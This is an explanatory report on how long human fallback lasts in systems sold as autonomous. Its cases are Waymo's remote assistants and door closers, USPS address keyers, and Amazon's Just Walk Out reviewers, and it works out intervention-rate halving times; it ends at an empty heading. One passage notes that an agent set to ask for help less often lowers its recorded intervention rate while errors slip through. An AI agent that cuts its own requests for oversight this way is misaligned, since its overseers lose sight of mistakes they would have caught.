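# How long human fallback lasts in systems sold as autonomous

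## What human fallback is and how its decline is measured

Many products sold as autonomous have depended on people to finish part of the work. For example, passengers in driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, sometimes leave a door open when they get out, and the taxi cannot drive on until someone shuts it. According to Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026), a pilot scheme in Atlanta alerts nearby workers for the delivery company DoorDash, one of whom closes the door. Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, reported one offer of $6.25 for taking the job and $5 more for finishing it, and payments of up to $24 a door through a towing app in Los Angeles. Waymo and DoorDash expect later Waymo vehicles to have automated doors, which would end this job. It is unclear how often the job comes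 up; a Waymo spokesperson said only that door problems were "not too common".

The door closers are an example of human fallback, which means people who do, correct or unblock work that a system sold as autonomous cannot finish alone. How long such help lasts and how fast the need for it shrinks matter for any forecast of when AI agents will run without supervision. Earlier products are one of the few sources of evidence, provided that everyone counts human help the same way.

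### Forms of human fallback

Sometimes a person does the whole task while the customer believes that software did it. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, a study of online piecework in France, call this "AI impersonation". One of their examples is Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an email assistant for scheduling meetings. Its founders answered every request by hand for eight months before they had code to do it. Another is Google Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables. In May 2019, people placed up to 25% of its calls.

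Live correction means changing the machine's output before it takes effect. Julie Desk moved to live correction once it had working software. The company said the software did 80% of the work correctly and operators corrected the other 20%, but operators also approved every reply before it went out. The intervention rate is therefore 20% if only corrections count and 100% if approvals count too. A driver who brakes because cruise control has let the gap to the car ahead shrink is also making a live correction. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, uses "supervise" for this combination of watching and responding.

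Other people review the system's work afterwards. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a transcriber who spent six months comparing recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant with the assistant's transcriptions and fixing the errors. By then the users already had their answers. Reviewers find mistakes and help engineers prevent later ones, but they can correct the original job only if someone can redo it.

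In another form of fallback, the machine flags a problem and a person responds. Postal keyers typed in addresses that sorting equipment could not read, and Waymo's remote assistants give advice when a taxi sends a request.

Finally, standby supervision is the work of a person who watches or is on call but rarely acts. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. A standby supervisor may be doing either. The cost depends on hours of attention, so a system with an intervention rate close to zero can still require one paid person per machine.

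The definition excludes people who label training data in advance, because they are not finishing any particular job for a customer. The boundary is not sharp, because the corrections that people make to a live product often become training data for the next version, as Tubaro and colleagues point out.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles and asked how they use remote workers. Several replied that their staff give advice and never drive, and some pointed to published definitions. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, cited a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body. Waymo cited the same document and *J3016*.

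An SAE International standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue a trip when its software meets a situation it cannot manage. The software still does all of the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) also limits assistance to guidance "without direct control of the vehicle", and calls the conditions that lead a vehicle to request it "triggers".

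In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls the vehicle's movement by braking, steering, accelerating or changing gear in real time, and can overrule the software. SAE International avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. A company can offer both remote advice and remote driving. Tesla told the senator in its letter that its staff normally advise but can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

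The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance matters for counting, because a remote driver is busy for as long as the vehicle moves, while a remote assistant may need only seconds. Waymo wrote that its software resolves most requests for assistance before any person answers, so the numbers of requests, answers and answers that changed the vehicle's plan can all differ widely. Job titles are also an unreliable guide, because one employee may fill several remote roles in a shift. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces the AVSC's list of these roles, which also includes monitoring, dispatching, customer support and talking to the police.

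Senator Edward J. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share that altered the driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies, notes that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people step in. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued in its reply that nobody has standardised such figures and that comparisons could mislead. That is a fair warning about comparing companies, but a weaker reason for a company to withhold its own trend, measured the same way each year. The AVSC's newest guidance, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), covers how companies train and assess the assistants.

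### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

"Unsupervised" can mean that nobody approves each step, that nobody is on call, or that nobody checks the results. A product can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A driverless taxi turns without approval, but people are on call to help it. A programming agent may work through the night with nobody on call, but someone may still review its code line by line in the morning. A shopping assistant may need a person to approve every purchase, even if nobody checks the order afterward.

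Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver deals only with obstacles the agent cannot get past, such as a missing password, and signs off consequential actions.
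- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

An agent with an approver is unsupervised only in that nobody approves each step, and it still needs someone on call for help. An agent with an observer needs neither step-by-step approval nor someone on call, though someone may still inspect what it produced.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers make separately from the agent's ability. A developer can therefore lower the intervention count by setting the agent to ask less often, even if its ability has not improved. Some mistakes that a person would have caught then go through.

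They propose an "assisted evaluation" as a remedy. The tester fixes a pass mark and runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent fails, the tester adds simple approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it passes, and records the least help that was enough. The proposal is only a sketch, but its central idea, that two intervention rates are comparable only if the finished work was equally good, also applies to taxis and parcels.

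### The intervention rate and its halving time

The intervention rate is the number of human interventions per unit of work, such as per mile, trip, order, image or session. The halving time is the time in which that rate falls by half. If the rate starts at r0 and takes the same time h for every halving, then after a time t it is

r(t) = r0 × 2^(−t/h)

To find h from two measurements, divide both sides by r0 and take logarithms to base 2, which gives log2(r(t)/r0) = −t/h. Rearranged, this is

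h = t / log2(r0/r(t))

In an invented taxi service, people step in 80 times per 1,000 trips at launch and 10 times per 1,000 trips three years later. The rate falls by a factor of eight, or three halvings, in three years, so h is one year.

Any two measurements that show a fall give a halving time, even if the decline was not steady. A third measurement can show that it wasn't. With a constant halving time of one year, the service should have had about 28 interventions per 1,000 trips at eighteen months. Suppose it had 12 instead. The rate then halved about every six and a half months in the first half of the period, but fell only from 12 to 10 in the second. At that later pace, the next halving would take 5.7 years, rather than the one year that a forecast based on the average would predict.

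Under this formula, the intervention rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. Each tenfold cut takes about 3.3 halvings. With a halving time of one year, the invented service would take a little over 13 more years to go from 10 interventions per 1,000 trips to one per million. How soon it could run without people depends heavily on which of those rates its owners, customers and regulators would accept.

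The measured decline also depends on whether requests for help are counted per mile or per hour. A taxi that needs help once an hour needs it every 15 miles at 15 mph and every 45 miles at 45 mph. Moving the fleet from city streets to faster roads would cut the rate per mile by two thirds even if the rate per hour stayed the same.

Companies also publish shares that can be mistaken for rates. Motional, another developer of driverless taxis, wrote in its letter to Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This could mean that total interactions fell nearly tenfold while all other kinds stayed level, or that the total stayed level while the other kinds grew about ninefold. The percentages therefore show that Motional largely solved one problem relative to the rest, but they can't be used to calculate a halving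 time for its need for people.

### From the rate to the number of people

The number of people busy at an average moment follows from the rate by multiplication:

people busy at once = machines × requests per machine-hour × hours per request

If 1,000 machines each send one request every five hours, and each request takes a person three minutes, then an average of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 10 people are busy. Ten people on duty would not be enough, because requests bunch together by chance and a queue would build up. Call centres decide how many extra staff they need with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies the formula to remote operators. The table applies it to the invented machines, assuming that requests arrive independently and that no more than 1% may wait.

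| Machines | People busy on average | People needed on duty | Machines per person on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 125 | 80 |

Goodall estimates that all driving in the United States would require 19,072 remote operators working in shifts, assuming one request per 397 vehicle-hours and five minutes per request. The request rate is a stand-in based on how often Waymo's test cars in California switched back to a human driver in 2018. About 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment, so at that rate some 2,500 operators would be busy on average. Most of the additional operators are needed to cover peak hours, shifts and days off.

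The assumption that requests are independent is weak, because one event can affect a whole city. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests for human confirmation from the company's taxis and a backlog that delayed some responses. Waymo had introduced those checks as a precaution in its early deployment and said it was revising them. Any later fall in requests may therefore come partly from a new rule about when taxis request confirmation.

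*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models such surges for a taxi fleet, using request rates from 2018. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles needed at most one operator per vehicle, even when requests came 500 at a time. That is a modest saving in staff compared with the table's 53 machines per person. Goodall considers a harsher case, an emergency lockdown in which every vehicle needs a remote driver at once. The 147,000 vehicles moving in Boston alone would overwhelm the whole country's operators.

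Total human work can grow even as the rate of intervention falls. Suppose the hypothetical taxi service tripled its business every year for three years, from 100,000 trips a month to 2.7 million, while cutting its rate from 80 to 10 interventions per 1,000 trips. Its monthly interventions would have risen from 8,000 to 27,000. Total work grows whenever the number of trips doubles faster than the rate halves. Waymo's statement to Markey that requests grow more slowly than miles is consistent with both a falling rate and a growing workload.

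Companies keep the rate private, so outsiders often have only a poor substitute, the staffing ratio, which is the number of machines or jobs covered by each person on duty. In the table, the ratio rises from 20 to 80 while each machine sends requests as often as before. Someone who used the ratio to measure the software would wrongly conclude that the request rate had halved twice. The ratio also rises if better screens let staff answer faster, if managers tolerate longer waits, or if the work passes to people who aren't counted as on duty, such as the door closers in Atlanta.

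Staffing can also affect the intervention rate. Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes a study of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. Five proved manageable, but with only three, some operators intervened too often, apparently because they had too little to do. Giving those operators two more vehicles could have lowered the recorded intervention rate without any change to the software.

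## Reading addresses for the US Postal Service

The US Postal Service (USPS) has relied on human fallback for more than thirty years, and its published figures are good enough to calculate a halving time. When its sorting machines cannot read an address, keyers in remote encoding centers type it in. The Postal Service opened the first of these centers in Salt Lake City in 1994. It expected the center to run for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). The staff celebrated the center's thirtieth anniversary in April 2024.

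### From unreadable envelope to barcode

Automated sorters need a barcode on every letter. Many business mailers print their own. USPS's *2000 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001) counts 83 billion such letters in 2000, about 59% of the total. For most of the rest, the Postal Service has to turn a written address into a barcode itself. USPS Office of Inspector General's *Phase I Remote Encoding Center Consolidation* (2000), an audit of the first closures, sets out the steps:

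1. At the mail plant, an optical character reader scans the envelope and tries to read the address. If it succeeds, it prints the barcode and the letter goes on to the sorters.
2. If it fails, a second system, the remote computer reader, works on the picture. The Postal Service added this step in autumn 1995.
3. If that fails too, the plant sends the picture to an encoding center over a telephone line. The letter stays at the plant.
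4. A keyer looks at the picture on a screen and types the missing parts of the address. Where the software has recognised some of it, the keyer gets that as well and needs fewer keystrokes.
5. The center sends the result back, and another sorting machine prints the matching barcode on the envelope. From then on, machines can sort the letter like any other.

Typing takes about 3.5 seconds per image, and keyers process 900 images an hour, according to USPS's *Key player*, a profile of a supervisor in Salt Lake City. If the keyer cannot read the address either, the letter drops into a reject bin and a local postal worker examines it by hand.

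Keyers see only the addresses that the software rejects. The Postal Service could have cut their work by letting the software guess more often, but its contracts discouraged this. Mayer (1999) reported in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* that the supplier, Lockheed Martin, could earn incentive payments for fewer errors as well as for reading more handwriting.

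Keying made financial sense because it cost less than sorting by hand. In a 2001 press release, USPS put the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. The cost of keying fell between the two. GAO's *Postal Service*, a 1995 cost comparison by Congress's auditors, estimated that using postal employees instead of contractors would add 14%, or $86 million a year, to the cost of handling 23 billion letters. That implies a total of about $700 million with postal employees, or $30 per 1,000 letters.

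### The number of images since 1997

According to GAO, remote keying began in 1991 at two test sites run by contractors. The Postal Service later took the work in-house and built 55 centers, though at one point it had expected to need up to 75. In 1997, when the system reached full size, the centers handled 19 billion images. Earlier totals were lower only because people were still sorting many of the letters that machines couldn't read by hand, so 1997 is the sensible year to measure from.

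The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, puts the workforce at about 32,000 keyers "at one time" and gives daily averages for 2021 and 2022. Mental Floss' *How Do Postal Workers Decipher Sloppy Handwriting?* gives a figure for about 2012. The most recent official figures come from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*, published for the anniversary in April 2024.

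| Year | Images a year | Images a day | Staff | Source for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19 billion | 52 million | about 32,000 at the peak | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| About 2012 | 2.4 billion | 6.6 million | not given | Mental Floss |
| 2015 | 2 billion | 5.5 million | over 1,600 | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2021 | 1.7 billion | 4.7 million | not given | The Postal Record |
| 2022 | 1.1 billion | 3 million | about 870 | The Postal Record |
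| 2024 | 0.84 billion | 2.3 million | over 730 | USPS |

When a source gives only a yearly or only a daily number, the table calculates the other using 365 days a year, since the Salt Lake City center never closes. *Key player* gives both numbers, 4.2 million images a day and just over 1.5 billion in twelve months, and they are consistent with this conversion. For 2022, USPS's *Handwriting hackers* gives 1.2 billion images a year, close to the table's 1.1 billion.

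The Postal Service reported that its remote barcoding system produced about 20 billion barcodes in 2000, slightly more than the figure for 1997. The 2000 total does not belong in the series because it appears to include letters that the remote computer reader read without a keyer.

There is little evidence for 2026. Upworthy's undated article *When the mail carrier can't read your handwriting* describes the center as open, with about 800 staff and less mail every year, but it also repeats a figure of over five million pieces a day that must be years old. If the count has kept falling since April 2024 at a rate between its long-run pace and its faster recent one, the center now handles 1.2 to 1.7 million images a day.

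### Halving times

The yearly count fell from 19 billion in 1997 to 0.84 billion in 2024, a factor of about 22.6. That is equivalent to halving every six years.

Up to 2015 the count halved about every five and a half years. The decline then slowed, and the daily count fell by only about 14% over the next six years. In 2021 there were about 1.7 billion images, compared with the 0.94 billion that the earlier trend would have given. The daily count then halved in about three years.

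The halving time is different when measured by the share of addresses that machines cannot read. According to the anniversary article, machines read fewer than half of the addresses they processed in the 1990s and about 99% in 2024. A fall in the unread share from 50% to 1% over the same 27 years is 5.6 halvings, or one every 4.8 years.

This second estimate is less reliable because the two percentages may not describe the same mail. The 1990s figure seems to cover only letters whose addresses a machine had to read, while the 99% may cover all letters, including the many that arrive already barcoded. Using the total for 2000 as a guide, nineteen billion images would have been about 13.5% of all letters, and a fall from 13.5% to 1% implies a halving time of 7.2 years. The estimate based on the image count falls between the two estimates and depends on fewer assumptions.

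USPS was already reporting a 99% read rate in July 2015, and the published rate has not changed since, although the number of images has more than halved. Rounding could hide an improvement, because unread shares of 1.4% and 0.6% both round to 1%. Individual plants can also differ from the national figure. At the Salt Lake City plant, about 75,000 of 3 million pieces a day, or 2.5%, are too hard for the machines, according to a CBS News story carried in Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*.

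If the peak of 32,000 keyers came in 1997, headcount has halved about every five years. It fell faster than the number of images, so images per employee roughly doubled, from about 590,000 a year to 1.15 million. Part of the gain came from pooling the work. In the early years each terminal served one city, and supervisors had to move keyers from the Salt Lake City terminals to the Albuquerque ones when the load shifted. Today any keyer can take an image from anywhere in the country. Many of the early keyers were part-time, so the gain per hour is probably smaller.

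At the 879 images an hour per keyer that The Postal Record gives, 2.3 million images a day would take an average of about 109 people keying at any moment. The center now employs almost seven times as many, because it has to cover nights, weekends, breaks and the Christmas rush.

### Why the work shrank

Better software explains most of the early decline. Mayer reported that remote computer readers handled 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53% by July 1999. By the end of 2000 they handled 72%. The unread share of handwriting therefore fell from 98% to 28% in about three years, halving in less than two years. Falling mail volume cannot be the reason, because total mail grew from 201.7 billion pieces in 1999 to 207.9 billion in 2000. USPS's *Postal Operations*, a chapter of its annual statement for 2002, lists 20 stand-alone centers still open and attributes the closures to better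 read rates.

Progress continued more slowly. USPS said in its 2003 annual report that its equipment could read almost 85% of letters. By 2009 the figure was 95% of mail, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009). If those percentages are comparable, the unread share halved about every four years between 2003 and 2009.

Falling mail volume was a later and smaller cause of the decline in images handled by keyers. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *The Postal Service in the 21st Century* (2023) dates the peak in mail volume to 2006, at 213 billion pieces, followed by a steep drop in the recession. By about 2012 the total was a little over 160 billion, roughly a fifth below its 1999 level. Keyers' images had by then halved almost three times since 1997, and the loss of mail accounts for about a third of one halving.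 Even if total mail had dropped by half between 1997 and 2024, that would explain only one of the 4.5 halvings in keyers' images over that period.

The decline of handwriting is harder to measure, because the Postal Service's figures do not separate handwritten envelopes from the rest. First-Class Mail, which includes personal letters, fell by 20% between 2000 and 2009 as correspondence moved online. In *Handwriting hackers*, manager Ryan Bullock names both fewer handwritten addresses and better technology as causes, but does not say how much each contributed.

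Any division of the decline in keying between better software and fewer handwritten letters would depend on the date, because each letter that people stopped writing saved less keying as the software improved. The trade magazine Mailing Systems Technology reports that the remote computer reader could read 2% of handwritten addresses in 1995 and 89% in a later year. If a billion fewer handwritten letters had reached it, keyers would have had 980 million fewer images to key at the 1995 rate, but only 110 million fewer at the later rate.

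New kinds of work, however, increased the need for human keyers. In 2002 the Postal Service began moving the keying of flats, which are large envelopes and magazines, from its plants to the encoding centers, and it planned to add parcels. The Salt Lake City keyers have since taken on change-of-address forms and customs declarations. In 2015 computers read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages, so a package was about twenty times as likely to need a person.

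As a result, the count for 2024 includes work that the count for 1997 did not, and the need for help with letters alone must have halved more often than once every six years. The Postal Service has not said how many of the 2024 images were of letters. If half were, the need for help with letters halved every 4.9 years. A smaller correction applies to flats. Until 2004, machines had to read the address on a flat again at each stage of sorting, so keyers could see the same item several times. According to the 2004 edition of *Postal Operations*, the Postal Service then began to store the first answer and reuse it, which reduced the number of images without any improvement in reading.

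Barbara Batin, the center's manager, told The Postal Record that the machines now handle the easier mail, leaving keyers with images that take a little more time. Keyers have slowed only slightly, from about 900 images an hour in the earlier profile to an average of 879 in 2022.

### The ten-year forecast

The ten years ended in 2004. If the number of images had halved steadily every six years, keyers would still have handled more than 8 billion that year, about ten times as many as in 2024. To reach the 2024 level by 2004, the number would have had to halve every 1.6 years from 1997 onward. The software improved at about that speed on handwriting between 1997 and 2000, so the forecast would have looked reasonable for a short time. The Postal Service could not keep up that pace, and even the 2024 level has not been low enough to close the center.

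The forecast was much more accurate for the typical center than for the last one. By the end of 2002, eight years after the Salt Lake City center opened, 35 of the 55 centers had closed. The 54th closure, in Wichita, Kansas, came in 2013. When a center closed, its remaining work went to the centers still open, and Salt Lake City gained staff while the national total shrank. KSL's *Poor penmanship not a problem for U.S. Postal Service* reports that Salt Lake City had close to 1,100 workers when only two centers were left. It had more than 1,600 in 2015, and the Tribune reported that it was hiring.

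Postal managers planned from the beginning to shrink the centers as the software improved, and they were right that the centers would shrink. They called them temporary in 1999 and again in 2009, but were less sure that the last ones would ever close. John Rapp, a USPS vice president, told Mayer in 1999 that more centers would close but that they might never become obsolete, because there might always be some mail that computers cannot read. His prediction has held up better than the ten-year plan. If the daily count halves every six years, it will take about 40 more years to fall from 2.3 million to 23,000.

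The Postal Service could end the work sooner by requiring customers to print addresses. Batin recalled that representatives of Canada Post once came to study the method but chose to require printed addresses instead. She doubts that the Postal Service will do the same, because she thinks its customers value handwritten mail.

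## Amazon's checkout-free shops

The Postal Service published enough counts over 27 years to show how fast its need for keyers fell, but Amazon's checkout-free shops have only one published intervention rate, from 2022, which Amazon disputes. The shops use a system called Just Walk Out, in which customers take what they want and leave, and Amazon charges them afterwards. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, Amazon introduced the system in 2016 at its first Amazon Go convenience store, in Seattle, and extended it to its larger Amazon Fresh grocery stores in 2020.

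### How the system builds a receipt

A shopper typically enters by tapping a card or scanning a palm, and the system links that payment method to a temporary code. Ceiling cameras follow where the shopper stands and where their hands are relative to the shelves (Amazon, 2023). The software adds a product to a virtual cart when the shopper takes it and removes it if they put it back. Small items such as chewing gum are hard for cameras to see, so weight sensors on the shelf detect when someone lifts one. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* adds that the software uses a 3D map of the shop and the retailer's product catalogue. In the original design, Amazon charged the card after the shopper left.

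If the software's confidence about who took what falls below a threshold, a person may check the video before Amazon sends the receipt, according to Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president and one of the system's inventors (interviewed in Del Rey, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, 2024). He said people also check a small sample of other cases, including some close to the threshold, because the system cannot audit itself.

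A former Amazon employee who worked on the first version in 2015 and 2016 and posts on the forum Hacker News as davidst says that these checks did not happen in real time. Recorded events went into a queue, and the wait depended on the queue's length and the number of reviewers.

The same staff label video to train the software, and this work comes in surges. When Amazon added a coffee machine to a shop, davidst recalls, the system at first sent every interaction with it to people for labelling. Checking a doubtful purchase before the receipt goes out is human fallback, but labelling old footage is not, because the customer's purchase is already complete. Doubtful purchases are also useful for training, so a single figure can easily include both jobs.

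### What The Information reported

In May 2023 Theo Wayt reported in The Information, a technology news site, that as of mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on Just Walk Out, whose jobs included labelling images and videos and double-checking some transactions. The story also reported about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Retail Insight Network's *Just Walk Out is a dud* (2024) quotes Wayt as dating the figure to mid-May 2022. Amazon has never published a figure, so this one rests on Wayt's reporting alone. An extract quoted in reply to davidst adds that the team had "repeatedly missed goals" for cutting reviews, and that the reliance on people partly explained why receipts could take hours.

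A large grocery trip can include several unclear moments that each need a review, so 700 reviews per 1,000 sales can involve fewer than 700 sales. If each reviewed sale needed three reviews on average, 700 reviews would cover only about 233 sales, or 23%. Later accounts often misstate the figure as people reviewing 700 of every 1,000 sales.

### How the story changed in April 2024

The 2023 story attracted little notice at first, but it spread in April 2024, after The Information interviewed Tony Hoggett, the head of Amazon's grocery stores, and reported that the company was removing Just Walk Out from its American Fresh stores. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), a line from the website Gizmodo went viral, which said the system had relied on "more than 1,000 people in India watching and labeling videos". Entrepreneur went further, describing off-site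 cashiers who watched on video what American shoppers picked up.

Online outlets had used a figure that was almost two years old to explain a new decision, and many readers now thought people were watching shoppers live. Wayt wrote a follow-up calling the episode a telling example of how online media spread and distort information.

In a written reply, Amazon (2024) called the reports "erroneous". It said that staff label real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the software, and do not watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts, which the software produces automatically. It added that human reviewers are common in AI systems where accuracy is very important.

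Amazon's representatives gave more detail:

- Nathan Strauss, a spokesman, told the trade publication Retail Dive that employees looked into "a small minority" of visits, when the technology could not determine what a shopper had taken. Entrepreneur reports the exchange. The main job of these employees, Strauss said, was to annotate video.
- Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge of the product, told Axios that workers in India watch some videos "after the fact" for training. In a small percentage of cases a team of "way less than 1,000" also helps to make sure that receipts are accurate.
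- Jenkins also told the research firm Forrester that the claims of heavy human intervention had "no factual basis". In Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* (2024), Jenkins says that small shops with largely identical layouts need little or no human help, while a completely new format sometimes needs manual work at launch.
- Kumar told Del Rey that Amazon had labelled a significant portion of the early transactions in its large shops, but not while the system was generating the receipts. Of the 700, Kumar said "that sounds high", and denied that it was a rate for receipts. Kumar would not give the current percentage.

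### Where the accounts conflict

Wayt's summary of the original story mentions labelling and double-checking, so Amazon's denial that people watched shoppers live contradicts the viral version more than it contradicts Wayt. Amazon and Wayt agree that people in India did both jobs. When the story first came out, Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged the work. Jenkins's phrase "no factual basis" therefore goes further than the company's earlier position.

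The two headcounts may also be compatible. The Information counted everyone whose job included labelling or reviewing in mid-2022, while Jenkins, in April 2024, described a team that helps with receipts. But Amazon disputed The Information's number in 2023, which suggests that some disagreement would remain even if both used the same date and definition.

The accounts conflict over how many of the 700 reviews Amazon needed to complete a sale. The Information linked the reviews to slow receipts, whereas Kumar attributed most of them to training. The reported target of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales gives some support to The Information. A target tied to sales makes more sense for a recurring operating cost than for training data, because the amount of footage worth labelling doesn't rise in proportion to sales.

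But the date supports Kumar's account. Amazon opened 44 Fresh stores in the United States and 19 in the United Kingdom between September 2020 and September 2022, most of them with Just Walk Out, so labelling would have been unusually heavy in mid-2022. The 700 most likely included both kinds of work, in proportions that nobody outside Amazon knows.

### From 700 reviews to the target

From 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, the numbers of halvings needed to reach 50 and 20 are:

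log2(700/50) = 3.8 and log2(700/20) = 5.1

Amazon therefore needed about four halvings to reach the top of its target range and just over five to reach the bottom. That would have taken four to five years at one halving a year, or 23 to 31 years at the Postal Service's long-run pace of one every six years.

Nobody outside Amazon can tell which pace was closer to the truth without a second dated figure. Amazon said after the 2023 story that the share of sales needing review had declined, but it gave no number. It later described the share as "a small minority", which is consistent with very different rates of decline. If there were 200 reviews per 1,000 sales in April 2024, the rate had halved about every 13 months since mid-2022. If there were 50, it had halved every six months and Amazon had reached its target. Both calculations would be wrong if the 700 included labelling and the later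 figure covered only checks on receipts.

Even a reliable new figure would be hard to compare with the old one, because the shops have changed. VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail* reports that Just Walk Out handled 36.7 million items in 17.7 million shopping sessions over about a year, or roughly two items per session. If the software was equally likely to be unsure about any item, and a typical grocery trip had contained 20 items, the move to two-item purchases would have cut reviews per sale by a factor of ten without any improvement in the software. That is 3.3 halvings, which is most of the way to the upper end of the target.

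### From Amazon's own shops to other people's

In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from 28 Fresh stores and two Whole Foods stores in the United States. British grocery stores and the Amazon Go shops kept it. In the Fresh stores, Amazon replaced the system with the Dash Cart, a shopping cart with a scanner, a scale and a screen that shows a running total. Shoppers sign in, scan items as they go and can see what the cart has recorded. Customers therefore took over some of the work of identifying products from the software and its reviewers.

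Amazon upgraded the Just Walk Out software that July. Retail IT Insights' *Amazon's Just Walk Out Technology Just Got Even More Accurate* (2024), which reprints the company's announcement, explains that the old system analysed a shopper's actions one after another. It could be slow to reach a confident answer when another customer or bad lighting obscured a camera's view, and it sometimes needed manual retraining. The new model analyses data from the cameras, weight sensors and other sources together. Amazon said that this reduced delays to receipts. It probably reduced human reviews too, since people review the uncertain cases, but the announcement does not give the number that remained.

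On January 27, 2026, Amazon announced that it would close every Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh store. Graziosi (2026) puts the total at 72, and Fortune (2026) counts 58 of these as Fresh stores, which leaves 14 Go shops. Most were due to close on February 1, but those in California were to stay open 45 days longer.

Sales to other businesses kept growing. Amazon reported more than 85 third-party locations in 2023, more than 140 in April 2024 and, most recently, more than 375 in five countries. The locations include stadiums, airports, hospitals and universities. Amazon also runs the system in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses. In late September 2026, VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) covered a new installation.

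Some newer versions avoid the recognition problem by using radio tags. In shops that sell clothing and fan merchandise, each product carries a tag, which antennas in an exit lane read. Amazon's *Improving the shopper experience with real-time cart visibility and higher accuracy* (2026) describes a screen that now shows shoppers the itemised total before they leave. If the total looks wrong, shoppers can call an employee to the lane with one tap. Retailers can see how often this happens in their own shops, but Amazon does not publish the intervention rate.

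Amazon has not published a newer review rate for the camera system either. It does publicise the falling cost of installation, but that doesn't show how many people check receipts. Reports also disagree about how quickly the cost fell. VendingMarketWatch says it has fallen by more than 50% since 2018, while an Amazon director quoted in Chain Store Age's *Amazon expands features, deployment of Just Walk Out* says it fell that much in 18 months.

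### Whether the reviewers explain the retreat

Retail Insight Network argues that Amazon dropped the technology from its grocery stores because labelling took too much labour and the software did not improve enough. Amazon gave other reasons. Kumar told Del Rey that people on a large grocery trip want to see their spending and coupons as they shop, which Just Walk Out could not show them. He also said the carts are always cheaper, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while Just Walk Out's depends on the floor area it covers.

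One of Amazon's reasons does involve human labour. The company was changing the layout and product range of its Fresh stores, and a spokesman told Del Rey that this would require significant retraining of Just Walk Out. People label the footage used for retraining, so each redesign would have given them more work.

Checking receipts probably cost Amazon less than the technology did. Nobody has published how long a review took, but if each took two minutes, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would come to 84 seconds of work per sale. A cashier could easily spend longer on a full cart, and would be paid American wages. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the system took 2,000 technologists and hundreds of millions of dollars in cloud computing, and installing it could mean extensive remodelling.

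Amazon's use of human reviewers explains even less about the 2026 closures, since the Fresh business was in trouble before the story about the reviewers appeared. Wayt and Wingfield (2023), in *How Amazon's Bricks-and-Mortar Dreams Hit a Wall*, reported that Amazon was closing some stores and delaying the opening of other finished ones. Amazon then began removing Just Walk Out from its American Fresh stores almost two years before it closed them. It said that it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding its own-brand stores.

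Amazon also closed its small Go shops, where, by Jenkins's account, the software needed the least help. EMARKETER's *Amazon pulls the plug on Fresh, Go stores* points out that shops selling snacks and drinks could bring in only limited revenue unless Amazon opened thousands of them. The company had reportedly planned to open 3,000 by 2021.

The system's survival in stadiums and airports does not show that Amazon reached its target either. Jenkins told Forrester that Just Walk Out makes sense in shops that earn a high profit per square foot. A stadium that charges a large markup on bottled water can afford more human checking per sale than a grocery store can, so the system could keep growing there even if the review rate had stopped falling.

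## Presto and Nate: products whose human labour led to legal action

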